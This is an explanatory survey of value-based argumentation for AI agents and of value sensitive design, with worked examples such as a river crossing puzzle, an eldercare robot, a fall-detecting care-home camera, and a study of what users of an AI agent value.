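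Their own framework therefore puts everyone's reasons into one shared theory and compares their strength. For each person, value and relevant proposition, a number represents how strongly the proposition bears on that value. If the number reaches the person's threshold, the reason is considered. In their example, a home assistant has information that one partner secretly smoked a cigarette, and must decide whether to reveal this while talking to the other partner. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3, and the other partner's autonomy has a weight of 2 because the information would help that partner make better-informed choices. Both reach the threshold of 2. The privacy argument is legitimate because the smoker owns the information and has not consented to its release. It defeats the weaker autonomy argument, so the assistant keeps the secret. If two more relatives each had an autonomy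 reason with a weight of 2, the result would be the same, because only the strongest reasons count.

This avoids the deadlock of the intersection rule, but it depends on comparing numbers between people. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that anyone who exaggerates how much they care gains influence over the outcome. They expect that in most cases designers will assign the weights or systems will infer them from context. That would make exaggeration harder, but somebody other than the smoker would then decide how much the smoker's privacy matters.

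Both this framework and the weighted one are supported only by worked examples, not by trials in homes or hospitals. Evidence is similarly limited in law, where value-based argumentation has its longest history. Prajescu and Confalonieri (2025) argue in *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* that argumentation suits legal explanation particularly well because people can contest each step, but they list empirical validation in judicial settings as an open problem.

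## How arguments about action acquire their values

In a value-based argumentation framework, the function *val* assigns each argument a value, but the framework does not specify where that value comes from. Someone has to decide, for example, that the value of the argument for taking the bus is thrift. Katie Atkinson, Trevor Bench-Capon and Peter McBurney use an argument scheme to supply the value. An argument scheme is a standard pattern of reasoning whose conclusion stands until someone raises a good objection.

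### The practical reasoning scheme

Atkinson and Bench-Capon start from an example by the philosopher Anthony Kenny. Someone has to be in London at 4.15 and the 2.30 train will get them there, so they decide to catch it. The decision may be a poor one even if both premises are true. An earlier train might be safer, the journey might have unwelcome consequences, and catching the train rules out other things they might prefer to do.

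The argumentation theorist Douglas Walton turned this kind of inference into a scheme: the agent has a goal, an action is sufficient for the goal, so the agent ought to do it. He added four critical questions, which concern other ways to reach the goal, whether the action is possible, the agent's other goals, and the action's other consequences. Atkinson and Bench-Capon object that if someone does find another way to reach the goal, Walton's scheme gives no reason to call it better or worse. Atkinson and colleagues add that "goal" is ambiguous. It can mean the direct effects of an action, the feature of the new situation that the agent was after, or the reason for wanting that feature. Their own scheme separates these, as in this argument for Ana's bus:

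- **Circumstances:** it is a quarter past nine and Ana is at home.
- **Action:** she should take the bus.
- **New circumstances:** she will be at the dentist's by ten, having paid only a bus fare.
- **Goal:** the journey will have cost her little.
- **Value:** this promotes thrift.

The last line is the value that *val* assigns to the argument. Every option gets Ana to the dentist's, so the argument must include a goal that taking the taxi would not achieve.

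### Seventeen critical questions

Atkinson and Bench-Capon list seventeen ways to challenge such an argument. The numbers in the table are theirs.

| Target | Critical questions | An objection to the bus |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Are the circumstances as the speaker believes (1)? Are they possible (12)? Is the action possible (13)? | The drivers are on strike. |
| Consequences | Will the action have the stated consequences (2)? Are those possible (14)? Will they include the goal (3)? Can the goal be realised at all (15)? | The fare has doubled. |
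| Alternatives | Would another action have the same consequences (5), realise the same goal (6) or promote the same value (7)? Does this action rule out one that would promote another value (11)? | Walking is free. |
| Side effects | Does the action also demote the same value (8), demote another value (9) or promote another value (10)? | Buses make Ana sick. |
| The value | Does the goal promote the value (4)? Is the value legitimate (16)? | Saving so little is meanness, not thrift. |
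| Other agents | Could someone else's action lead to a different result (17)? | A full bus may not stop. |

Question 10 can challenge an argument *against* an action, although it looks more like support than criticism. If Ana's brother says she should avoid the bus for the sake of her health, she can reply that taking the bus saves money.

In *States, Goals and Values*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon also sort the questions by when they arise. Questions 2–4 and 12–16 come up while someone is building a model of the problem. Questions 1 and 17 concern the agent's actual situation and what others will do. Questions 5–11 concern the choice itself, where the ranking of values decides which objections succeed.

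### Labelling moves with values

To generate these arguments automatically, a program needs a model of what each action would do. Atkinson and Bench-Capon use an action-based alternating transition system, a structure that Michael Wooldridge and Wiebe van der Hoek devised for several agents acting at once. Its main parts are:

- a finite set of states *Q*, including the initial state *q*<sub>0</sub>, with a list of the propositions that are true in each;
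- a set of agents, each with its own actions, and the preconditions of those actions;
- a function τ that takes a state and a joint action and returns the next state.

A joint action consists of one simultaneous action by each agent, whether or not they cooperate. An agent may therefore be unable to determine the next state alone. In *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon adopted these transition systems to handle such cases.

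They then add a set of values *V* and a function δ that labels each move:

δ(*q*, *q′*, *v*) is + if moving from *q* to *q′* promotes *v*, − if it demotes *v*, and = if it does neither.

Value labels belong to moves from one state to another because the same state can be a gain or a loss, depending on the state before it. Having $100 promotes wealth only for someone who had less before.

An agent has an argument for its part in a joint action *j* if τ(*q*<sub>0</sub>, *j*) = *q′*, some proposition changes its truth value between *q*<sub>0</sub> and *q′*, and δ(*q*<sub>0</sub>, *q′*, *v*) is + for some value *v*. A program can raise critical questions by searching the model. It can raise question 9 if it finds another value *w* for which δ(*q*<sub>0</sub>, *q′*, *w*) is −, and question 7 if it finds a different joint action that leads to a state *q″* for which δ(*q*<sub>0</sub>, *q″*, *v*)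 is +.

### The river crossing

Atkinson and Bench-Capon demonstrate the method on the river puzzle of the farmer with the seeds, the chicken and the dog. His boat holds only one of them besides himself. Without the farmer there, the dog will eat the chicken and the chicken will eat the seeds. The farmer has five values, in this order:

1. Keeping the chicken and keeping the seeds, which rank equally.
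2. *Progress*. Taking a possession to the far bank promotes it, and repeating an earlier state demotes it.
3. *No returns*, a weaker form of progress. Bringing a possession back demotes it.
4. *Friendship*. Travelling with the dog promotes it.

At each state the farmer compares the available moves by their labels alone.

| Near bank | Far bank | Choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer, dog, chicken, seeds | | Take the chicken over | It promotes progress. Any other crossing loses the chicken or the seeds, and waiting repeats a state. |
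| Dog, seeds | Farmer, chicken | Row back alone | It affects no value. Waiting or taking the chicken back repeats a state. |
| Farmer, dog, seeds | Chicken | Take the dog over | It promotes progress and friendship. Taking the seeds promotes only progress. |
| Seeds | Farmer, dog, chicken | Bring the chicken back | It demotes only *no returns*. Rowing alone loses the chicken, and the other moves repeat a state. |
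| Farmer, chicken, seeds | Dog | Take the seeds over | It promotes progress. |
| Chicken | Farmer, dog, seeds | Row back alone | It affects no value. Bringing the dog promotes friendship but demotes *no returns*, which ranks higher. |
| Farmer, chicken | Dog, seeds | Take the chicken over | It promotes progress. |

After seven crossings everything is on the far bank, and they all go home.

### Does the farmer need to look ahead?

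Atkinson and Bench-Capon conclude that the puzzle needs no look-ahead, because the farmer only has to pick the best next move at each step. This is true of their model only because of how they define and rank the values.

If repeating a state did not demote *progress*, the farmer could wait on the far bank with the dog and the chicken without demoting anything, whereas bringing the chicken back would demote *no returns*. He would therefore wait for ever and never fetch the seeds. The penalty for repetition makes waiting worse than a step backwards. Atkinson and Bench-Capon justify this ranking by saying that a step backwards may be on the path to a solution. The ranking thus depends on the modeller's foresight, and the farmer doesn't need to look ahead himself.

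The order of the two lowest values also matters. If the farmer ranks friendship above *no returns*, the first five crossings stay the same, but on the sixth he brings the dog back. His best move is then to take the chicken over, which leaves the dog alone on the near bank. If he then rows back alone, the chicken eats the seeds, and every other move repeats an earlier state. Waiting is the least bad option, so he never goes back for the dog. A program that searched a few moves ahead would have avoided this.

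The penalty also requires a record of earlier states. The function δ compares only two states, so it cannot show whether the farmer has been in the second one before unless each state's description includes the history of the journey.

The scheme looks only one step ahead, so it cannot cleanly justify an action whose purpose is to make something else possible later. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list this as a limitation in *States, Goals and Values* and add further schemes for such longer-term reasons in *Taking the Long View*.

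### Value functions in a BDI agent

Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney (2005), in *Generating Intentions Through Argumentation*, proposed using the scheme in BDI agents. Atkinson and colleagues set out an extended agent with four kinds of information:

- **Beliefs about the world.** Each proposition has a certainty at a given time, from −1 (definitely false) to 1 (definitely true).
- **Actions.** Each has preconditions and expected results.
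- **Desires.** Each comes with the conditions that would satisfy it.
- **Values.** Each entry is a triple (*v*, *d*, *prom*), where *prom* is a number from −1 to 1 for how far satisfying desire *d* promotes value *v*.

The agent has an argument for an action if it does not believe that the action's preconditions are false, it expects the result to satisfy a desire, and that desire has a positive number for some value.

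Each critical question becomes a test on this information. In the story of Hal and Carla, Carla wants her property to stay intact. Hal would frustrate that desire by taking her insulin, so she can object that his action demotes another value. She can also object that he would endanger her life by leaving her without insulin. But she only assumes that he would leave none, so her beliefs also support the reply that this may not happen. Hal knows that she has plenty, so he can make the stronger reply that it will not happen. The agent then resolves the conflicts with a value-based argumentation framework, and the actions in the accepted arguments become its intentions.

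The main attacks that Atkinson and colleagues define depend only on whether *prom* is above or below zero. A desire that promotes health by 0.9 and one that promotes it by 0.1 therefore support equally strong arguments. They mention applications to medical treatment, a property case and a political debate. The political application, however, required them to model how far an action promotes a value, they say. Numerical methods for choosing plans also use such amounts.

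### Arguing about what a value means

Two people may both value fun but disagree about whether living downtown is fun. Van der Weide, Dignum and colleagues object in *Arguing About Preferences And Decisions* that the version of the scheme in Atkinson, Bench-Capon and McBurney's *Computational Representation of Practical Argument* gives the two people no way to discuss this. Question 4 lets one agent deny that moving downtown promotes fun, but neither agent can give a reason beyond the output of its own valuation function.

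They also object to the amount of work labelling takes. With *n* states and *m* values, δ has *m* × *n*<sup>2</sup> possible inputs. The river crossing has five values and ten states in which nothing gets eaten, which gives 500 inputs. A modeller can reduce the work by skipping pairs of states that no action connects, but it still grows quickly.

Van der Weide and colleagues represent a value as a *perspective*, an ordering of outcomes from worse to better. They break an abstract perspective down into more concrete ones until each depends on a single measurable attribute. Their example is a house buyer who lives in a suburb and whose income has just risen.

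| | Neighbourhood | Size | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current house | Suburb | 60 m² | $0 |
| House A | Downtown | 50 m² | $220,000 |
| House B | Village | 100 m² | $190,000 |

For this buyer, fun depends on how central the neighbourhood is, and comfort depends on quiet and size. The buyer can argue that house A is more central, therefore more fun, and therefore preferable. Someone else can attack one of these steps, for instance by replying that fun means living close to nature.

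The buyer ranks costs above fun and fun above comfort. Moving downtown would be more fun, but staying in the suburb would be cheaper and more comfortable. An argument may involve several perspectives, so whether it defeats another depends on the perspectives the two do not share. The costs argument defeats the fun argument, and the buyer stays.

Van der Weide and colleagues admit that this ranking gives strange results, since a house that is one dollar cheaper would rank above a more central one. The problem is even worse in their own example, where staying put costs nothing, so the ranking rules out every house with a price, however good. They suggest adding distances between attribute values to show how large each difference is.

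Perspectives can also justify goals. The buyer may adopt an *optimising* goal, which only the best achievable outcome satisfies, or a *satisficing* goal, which any good enough outcome satisfies. The buyer satisfices on size, accepting any house of at least 60 m², but optimises on centrality, accepting only houses downtown. Van der Weide and colleagues leave open how an agent could justify its view of what is good enough.

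### Deriving goals from values

Atkinson and Bench-Capon's later paper *States, Goals and Values* makes the labels open to argument in a different way, by replacing the fixed function δ with rules that relate values to goals. One rule might be that a move promotes happiness if "Ana is successful" is false before it and true after it, which gives the agent an achievement goal. Rules with the other combinations of true and false give the remedy, maintenance and avoidance goals described earlier.

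The agent then doesn't need a fixed list of desires. Its beliefs determine which state it thinks it is in, the rules determine which moves from there would promote a value, and the agent chooses among those moves using its ranking of values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon argue that this reproduces the BDI process and explains it better, because "I want it because I want it" is not a satisfactory reason. They accept that an agent must take something as given, and prefer to start with values.

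In one example, Mary and Jane are each offered a well-paid job in Australia that would make them famous, but their partners would stay in Britain. Both value money, relationships and happiness. Moving promotes money for both and leaves relationships unaffected, since each would still have a partner. But Jane's rule for happiness depends on success, while Mary's depends on living in the same country as her partner. They may therefore rank the three values identically and still choose differently. Because the rules are explicit, Mary can ask Jane whether a long-distance relationship would make her happy.

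If one of them accepts both rules, moving promotes happiness but also demotes it, so the ranking of values cannot determine whether she should move. Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest using a general principle such as loss aversion, which puts goals that prevent a loss before goals that bring a gain and would lead her to stay.

Rules can also contain thresholds. Suppose a worker earns $10 an hour for eight hours a day and stops caring about extra money above $75. At $80 a day, she has no reason to work overtime, and a pay rise does not give her one. If her employer cuts the rate to $9, her income drops to $72, and a ninth hour would raise it to $81. She then accepts the overtime, as long as she keeps enough free time. A ranking of money and leisure would not be enough to predict this.

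Explicit rules can also help agents anticipate one another. Two trains are waiting to enter a tunnel where they could collide. Both rank safety above progress, so both wait indefinitely. Suppose the eastbound train counts a move as progress only when it knows the tunnel is safe. If the westbound train knows this rule, it can answer question 17 by inferring that the eastbound train has no argument for entering, so the westbound train can go safely.

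### From single actions to plans

An agent usually needs a sequence of actions to reach its goal, and different steps may affect different values. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (Luo, Liao and Gabbay, 2022) applies argumentation to whole plans. Its program first verifies that a plan achieves the goal, and records each value that some step promotes or demotes. Every promotion becomes an argument for the plan, and every demotion becomes a "blocking argument" against it. Arguments for different plans attack each other, and so do arguments for and against the same plan. Which attacks succeed depends on how the values are ranked.

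In one example, a robot has to reach a pharmacy to buy medicine for its user. It ranks safety first, its own good condition second and privacy third.

| Plan | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Cut through the neighbour's garden | | Demotes privacy |
| Take the path and cross the road away from the crosswalk | Promotes privacy | Demotes safety |
| Take the path, use the crosswalk and step through water | Promotes privacy and safety | Demotes good condition |

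The safety argument for the crosswalk plan defeats both the objection about water and the privacy argument for crossing elsewhere. The only preferred extension supports the crosswalk plan, so the robot crosses safely and gets wet.

This result depends on Luo and colleagues counting use of the crosswalk as promoting safety. One could equally say that it only avoids demoting safety. Then the crosswalk plan has only privacy in its favour, and the more important objection about water defeats it. The objection about safety still defeats the second plan, and the garden route has nothing in its favour. The robot is left with no acceptable plan, so its user gets no medicine.

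Achieving the goal does not itself count as a reason for a plan. If a plan reached the pharmacy without affecting any value, there would be no argument for it, so the robot could never choose it.

Luo and colleagues assume that the agent can compare any two values. *Practical reasoning using values* (Teze, Perelló-Moragues and colleagues, 2019) drops this assumption and arranges the values in a tree, with broad values above narrower ones. If an agent has ranked two broad values, the same ranking applies to the narrower values under them; otherwise, those narrower values remain incomparable. The paper illustrates the method with policies for farmers' use of water, where economic development may conflict with environmental protection.

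### Justifying the choices of a duty-driven robot

Argumentation can also explain decisions that an agent reaches by other means. Liao, Anderson and Anderson (2018), in *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent*, apply it to a robot that looks after an elderly person. Its values take the form of seven duties, such as preventing harm and respecting autonomy. In each situation, a decision tree rates how far each action satisfies or violates each duty. These are the ratings for four of its six actions when a patient has refused medication after a reminder (the other three duties are at zero for all four):

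| Action | Stay ready for work | Prevent harm | Do good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warn the patient that it will notify an overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify the overseer | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Return to the position where it waits for tasks | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Charge its battery | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The robot compares actions with a principle that a program learned from pairs of actions on which ethicists agreed. The principle has ten clauses, each of which lists minimum differences between two actions. Under one clause, an action is preferable if it meets all of these conditions:

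- It is at least one degree better at preventing harm.
- It is no worse at preventing prolonged immobility.
- It is at most one degree worse at honouring commitments.
- It is at most two degrees worse at doing good.

The clause sets no effective limit for the other three duties, including autonomy. Warning is two degrees better than charging at preventing harm and meets the other conditions, so it is preferable to charging. It is also preferable to notifying the overseer, which differs only in violating autonomy more. The robot therefore warns the patient.

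The original robot could sort its actions in this way but could not explain the result. Liao and colleagues construct an argument for each action from its ratings, and attacks between arguments from the clauses. The ratings for warning, together with the clause above, defeat the argument for charging. The explanation is that preventing some harm matters more here than staying ready, even if it somewhat reduces autonomy. The duty to do good does not affect the result, since both actions violate it equally.

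A separate framework handles disputed facts. If a robot's sensors report both that the battery is low and that it is fully charged, the reports attack each other. Evidence that the battery is abnormal defeats the "fully charged" report, so the robot concludes that the battery is low.

Liao and colleagues prove that the framework accepts an action in at least one extension exactly when the robot's own procedure could rank it first. But the proof assumes that every such action has an argument, and their definition normally creates one only for actions that satisfy at least one duty. They assume that all other actions are always worse, which contradicts the principle. Under several of its clauses, an action that left every duty unaffected would be preferable to charging. If the robot could choose only between these two, it would take the neutral action, while the framework would justify charging.

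Liao and colleagues also do not represent the link between a clause and the ethicists' cases behind it. A patient who asks why preventing harm should outweigh autonomy can therefore learn from the explanation which clause the robot applied, but not which judgements led to it.

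## Value sensitive design: from stakeholders' values to requirements

Value sensitive design (VSD) is a method for accounting for human values throughout the design of a technology. It helps people decide what to build, whereas value-based argumentation gives a running program values to reason with. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn began developing VSD at the University of Washington around 1990. In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning define a value as whatever a person or group considers important in life. This definition includes both morning tea and clean air, but the method concentrates on values with moral weight. They list thirteen of these as a starting point, including privacy, trust, autonomy, accountability and human welfare.

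### Three kinds of investigation

A VSD project combines conceptual, empirical and technical investigations.

| Investigation | What it takes in | What it produces |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | The proposed technology, and philosophical and other writing on the values it may affect | A list of the people affected, a working definition of each value, and likely conflicts |
| Empirical | Interviews, surveys, experiments and observation | Evidence of how people understand and rank the values, and of whether a design serves them |
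| Technical | Existing mechanisms, or values that a new one should support | An account of which values a mechanism helps or hinders, or a new design |

Technical and empirical investigations can look alike, but technical investigations examine the technology and empirical ones examine people. A technical investigation might compare two video links between offices and find that a blurred picture favours privacy, while a sharp one lets colleagues see who is in. An empirical investigation would ask the colleagues which they prefer, or observe how they behave with each.

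The investigations have no fixed order, and the results of one can change another. An early project dealt with browser cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer. It went like this:

1. A conceptual investigation drew on US guidelines for research with human subjects. It defined informed consent by five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement.
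2. A technical investigation applied these criteria to successive versions of Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer. The browsers had improved since 1995, but in 1999 they still accepted all cookies by default and did not explain the possible harms and benefits.
3. The researchers then modified the Mozilla browser. A sidebar showed each cookie as a site set it, and users could click on the entry to learn more or to manage the cookie.
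4. Empirical tests during this work drew attention to distraction. People who face too many requests for consent may start to accept or refuse by rote.
5. The researchers added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, to their definition of informed consent.

The tests therefore changed the definition of the value as well as the software.

### Direct and indirect stakeholders

Direct stakeholders interact with a system or its output. Indirect stakeholders are all the other people affected by its use. Friedman and colleagues observe that designers often ignore indirect stakeholders, even those with a great deal at stake. The designers of many medical record systems, for example, catered to doctors, nurses, hospitals and insurers but gave too little attention to patients' privacy.

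Another project tested a large screen that showed office workers a live view of the plaza outside. The workers were direct stakeholders. The people crossing the plaza, who did not know that their images appeared on the screen, were indirect stakeholders. The researchers surveyed 750 of them and interviewed 30. More women than men were concerned about their privacy, whether the pictures went to a nearby office or to Tokyo, which the researchers would not have learned by studying only the office workers.

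Some technologies affect almost everyone in some way. Friedman and colleagues therefore suggest giving priority to indirect stakeholders whom the system affects strongly, and to large groups that it affects somewhat.

### The value hierarchy

An instruction to protect privacy is too general for an engineer to build from. In 2013 the philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the *value hierarchy* to address this problem. It is a tree with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, explains that designers can read it in either direction. Reading down, they *specify* each value as norms for the situation at hand, and each norm as requirements. Reading up, they ask what a requirement is for, which leads to a norm and then to a value. This can reveal unstated values that a design already serves.

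IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?* uses autonomy as an example. One norm is to refrain from steering users' decisions, and possible requirements are to show all available options and list their pros and cons. The guide stresses that values, norms and requirements are linked by translation, not deduction, so two competent teams could start from the same value and arrive at different requirements.

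Before specifying a value, designers have to decide what they mean by it. Van de Poel distinguishes three conceptions of privacy, which would lead to different versions of a camera in a care home:

| Conception of privacy | What it requires | What it could mean for the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | Others do not learn the information | Record as little as possible and delete it soon |
| Control | People decide what to share, with whom and for what purpose | Let each resident choose who may see the pictures, and change their mind |
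| Contextual integrity | Information flows in ways that suit the setting | Send pictures of a fall to care staff, but not to an insurer |

### A fall-detecting camera in a care home

In *Reduction of Time on the Ground Related to Real-Time Video Detection*, Bayen, Nickels and colleagues (2021) studied such a camera system in six Californian facilities for people with dementia. The system detects when someone is on the bedroom floor, telephones the staff and gives them a video of the fall. The requirements in this hierarchy come from that system, and the norms are reconstructed from those requirements.

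| Value | Norm | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Staff should reach a resident soon after a fall | Watch the bedroom day and night, and telephone staff when someone is on the floor |
| Safety | Staff should be able to judge how serious a fall was | Give them the video of the fall |
| Privacy | Nobody should watch residents wash or use the toilet | Put no camera in the bathroom |
| Privacy | Nobody should overhear conversations | Disable audio recording |
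| Privacy | Nobody should film residents against their will | Get consent, and leave out any resident who objects |
| Privacy | People should know when they enter a filmed room | Put a sign on the door |

The case for safety is strong, since residents could not get up alone after 97.6% of the falls with full timing data. But the two values conflict in the bathroom, where residents also fall and the camera cannot see them. The study's count of 350 falls in private spaces combines bedrooms and bathrooms, so it does not show how many falls this rule left undetected.

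Van de Poel describes four strategies for conflicts between values, and each could apply here:

- *Optimising* puts both values on a common scale and picks the design with the best total. Someone must then decide how many minutes on the floor are as bad as one hour of filming in the bathroom.
- *Satisficing* sets a minimum for each value and accepts any design that meets both. Someone must set the minimums.
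- *Respecification* looks for another acceptable reading of a value. If privacy only requires that nobody can recognise the resident, a depth camera in the bathroom might be acceptable. If it requires that nothing observes the resident at all, a depth camera is no better than an ordinary one.
- *Innovation* looks for a new design that avoids the conflict. *A Comparative Overview of Technological Advances in Fall Detection Systems* mentions pressure and vibration sensors as less intrusive alternatives to cameras.

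Someone also has to judge what counts as "soon" in the first norm. After the telephone alerts began, staff reached 76.6% of fallen residents within ten minutes, but the value of safety does not determine whether that is good enough.

People in a care home may also disagree about how much each value matters. In *Implementing monitoring technologies in care homes for people with dementia*, staff and relatives generally considered effects on privacy slight compared with the need to keep residents physically safe. Residents may see it differently, and *Experiences of using surveillance cameras as a monitoring solution at nursing homes* notes that not everyone wants a camera in their room. Interviews can uncover more precise wishes. Friedman and colleagues imagine an older person who is happy for the family to know that someone is visiting, but not who it is. This suggests that the system should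 report a visitor's presence without showing a picture, a requirement that would be missed if the only choice were between filming and not filming.

The residents in the Californian study had severe cognitive impairment, so a legal representative, usually a relative, had to consent for them. Residents could still refuse, in words or by any other sign, which gave more weight to their present wishes than to the representative's decision. Of the 193 residents, 66 took part.

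The average time residents spent on the floor fell from 43.2 minutes in the first two months to 13.6 minutes in the last four. At first, 8 of 26 falls left a resident on the floor for over an hour, and by the end none did. However, there was no comparison group, and employees of the company that makes the system co-wrote the study. The telephone alerts also cannot account for the whole improvement, because the average had already fallen to 22.9 minutes before they started, when staff were only reviewing videos each week.

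### What remains in the finished program

A camera built to these requirements would need a telephone number to call and software that recognises a person on the floor. The program would not have to represent safety or privacy, so these values would be implicit, in Morgan and Wyner's terms. The reasons for the requirements would be in the design documents and in the memories of the people who wrote them.

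If a resident falls in the bathroom and shouts for help, the program cannot determine that safety now matters more than privacy and switch on a microphone, because its designers settled that question in advance for every case. The program also cannot explain to a resident's daughter why there is no sound, although a member of staff with the value hierarchy could.

A team using VSD could still decide that its agent should reason with explicit values, and some researchers have agents use value trees to choose among plans at run time.

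### When the product keeps learning

A conventional product keeps the features its designers gave it until someone changes them. Umbrello and van de Poel (2021) argue in *Mapping value sensitive design onto AI for social good principles* that machine learning can "disembody" a value that the original design embodied. They imagine a tax office that trains a program to select declarations for a fraud check. Its designers want freedom from bias, so they exclude ethnicity from the data, and postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The program may still copy biases from officials' past decisions, or come to behave as if it followed a biased rule that nobody wrote. Such a bias is emergent, because nobody intended or foresaw it, and opaque, because inspecting the program may not reveal it.

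The same could happen to a fall detector that learned from the staff's reactions. Of the 272 events that Bayen and colleagues could classify by severity, 93 were "behavioral falls", in which a resident went down to the floor slowly, intentionally and safely but did not get back up. If staff often dismissed these alerts, the detector might learn to stop sending them. Some residents would then lie on the floor longer, although nobody had decided to lower the safety standard.

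Umbrello and van de Poel propose three additions to VSD for AI.

Seven existing principles for socially beneficial AI serve as norms, the middle layer of the hierarchy. They include testing a system in small steps before wider release, protecting privacy and consent, removing irrelevant variables that could cause unfairness, and giving explanations suited to their audience.

They also separate the values that a design should *promote* from those it must *respect*. Promoted values become criteria to meet as far as possible. They suggest taking these values from the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Respected values become constraints that every acceptable design must satisfy. For these they use four principles from a European Union expert group: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. For the camera, reducing the time a resident spends on the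 floor could be a criterion, and not filming residents who refuse could be a constraint. No improvement in response time would justify filming someone who had refused. If the two values were combined in a weighted total instead, a large enough improvement would permit it.

Finally, the process extends over the product's whole life. Designers analyse the context, identify values, formulate requirements and test prototypes. After release, they monitor the system and start another round if the system has drifted or had unexpected effects.

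Umbrello and van de Poel illustrate their process with Corona Datenspende, a German app from 2020 through which people could share health data from their watches and phones. Its designers could protect privacy through technical choices such as pseudonyms. But use of the app might stop being voluntary if employers began to demand it, and designers could not learn this from the code. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore recommend trials of increasing size, as with new drugs. They applied their process to the app after its release, so the example shows how to use the process but not whether it leads to a better app.

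Monitoring also requires something to measure. Umbrello and van de Poel suggest training the tax program to optimise fairness as well as fraud detection. Fairness would then be represented numerically in training, not just described in the design documents.

### A standard for the process

The engineers' association IEEE (2021) approved a standard for this kind of work, IEEE 7000, in June 2021, and an international version followed in 2022. IEEE's *Standard model process for addressing ethical concerns during system design* (2022) describes how to elicit and rank ethical values with selected stakeholders and trace them through to the design.

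Spiekermann and Winkler (2022), in *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000*, present a method built on the standard that combines it with risk management and software engineering. It has three main steps:

1. The organisation describes the planned system, its context and its stakeholders.
2. It looks for values from several ethical perspectives. It asks about benefits and harms, about effects on people's character, and about duties, then groups the answers by value and ranks them.
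3. It turns the ranked values into "ethical value requirements", and uses risk analysis to derive technical and organisational requirements from them.

For the camera, this would leave a record connecting privacy to the norm about conversations, and that norm to the disabled audio, so an auditor could check each connection. Following the standard shows that an organisation considered and ranked privacy, but because the standard regulates the process, it doesn't show that the ranking was correct.

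A value-based process can also lead to a decision not to build something. In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) asked eight Korean Christians to keep prayer diaries, then showed 21 participants designs for four AI prayer assistants. Participants cared most about authenticity, meaning a genuine connection with God, and often felt that the mere presence of AI reduced it. Kwon and colleagues conclude that designers should recognise not using AI as a legitimate choice.

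### What users of an AI agent care about

Design methods try to anticipate which values will matter in use. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined the values people raised after they had started using OpenClaw, an open-source agent released in November 2025 that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps.

Ma and colleagues collected 1,100,308 Reddit posts and comments from 31 January to 26 April 2026 that mentioned OpenClaw or its earlier names. A language model selected 187,479 accounts of first-hand experience. GPT-5 mini then labelled each account with the main value at stake, the part of the agent involved, whether the agent had met the value, and any outcome for the user. This left 73,093 posts for the main analysis. Of the 21 values in the coding scheme, 12 came from Friedman and colleagues' list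 and nine were new.

Autonomy (19.9% of posts) and dependability (19.8%) came up most often, followed by affordability (14.0%), careful use of resources (8.9%) and usability for everyone (8.3%). Ma and colleagues sorted the 21 values into six groups.

| Value group | What it concerns | Posts in which the value was met |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous operation | The user's goals and state of mind while the agent acts | 77.3% |
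| Reviewability | Whether users can see, approve and answer for what the agent does | 53.9% |
| Affordable operation | The money and resources it consumes | 47.9% |
| Dependable operation | Whether it keeps working and users can repair it | 46.9% |
| Bounded reach | What it may access, and who controls that | 44.4% |
| Equitable access | Who is able to use it at all | 42.8% |

The underlying language model was the most common topic, at 26.4% of posts. But four of the six groups focused unusually often on conditions users set around the agent's work. Of the posts about affordable operation, 54.4% discussed what the agent consumed and billed for, compared with 13.0% of all posts. Of the posts about bounded reach, 46.5% discussed what the agent could reach, compared with 8.2% of all posts.

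Ma and colleagues call this pattern *value-sensitive delegation*, in which a value depends on a condition that the user sets and on whether the user can still change that condition in time. One user discovered charges for 48 automatic checks a day for anything scheduled. A spending alert would have come after the money was spent, so they recommend a spending limit that the agent cannot exceed. They also recommend giving agents narrow access by default and letting users write their own tests of whether a task is complete. In effect, these users were specifying the bottom layer of a value hierarchy themselves.

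The study also distinguishes three forms of oversight. A *gate* is a limit that the user sets once, such as a rule that no message goes out without human approval. A *record* lets the user check the work afterwards. A *request* interrupts the work so that the user can make a decision. Users said gates and records were easy to live with, but complained about requests that repeated a question they had already answered or appeared on a screen that nobody was watching.

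Among the 44,767 posts that mentioned an outcome, the value was met in 67.7% of those about whether the agent did the task well, but in only 34.7% of those about its cost, 29.4% of those about the work of supervising it and 10.7% of those about risk. Part of this gap comes from how the categories were defined. A post counted as being about risk only if it reported or clearly anticipated harm, so it would seldom describe a value as met.

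Six people checked the labels on 400 posts and found the model at least 90% accurate for every type of label. However, they could see the model's labels while they worked, they had used the same posts to develop the coding scheme, and rare categories were less reliable. The percentages describe posts by early users on one website, and one person may have written many of them. Because these users are direct stakeholders, the sample provides little evidence about indirect stakeholders, such as people who receive the agent's messages.

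### Objections and replies

People can consider the wrong things important, such as, in Van de Poel's example, treating people of another race or gender differently. The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in 2011 that VSD has no ethical theory for separating moral values from whatever stakeholders happen to want. Friedman and David Hendry later committed the method to human well-being, justice and dignity. Van de Poel replies that the method should not be tied to one theory, because designers work amid moral disagreement. *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) also favours using several theories, because each draws attention to different aspects of a technology. This makes designers less likely to overlook a value, but it does not help them choose when the theories disagree. Well-being and dignity can themselves conflict, for example over a camera in the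 bathroom.

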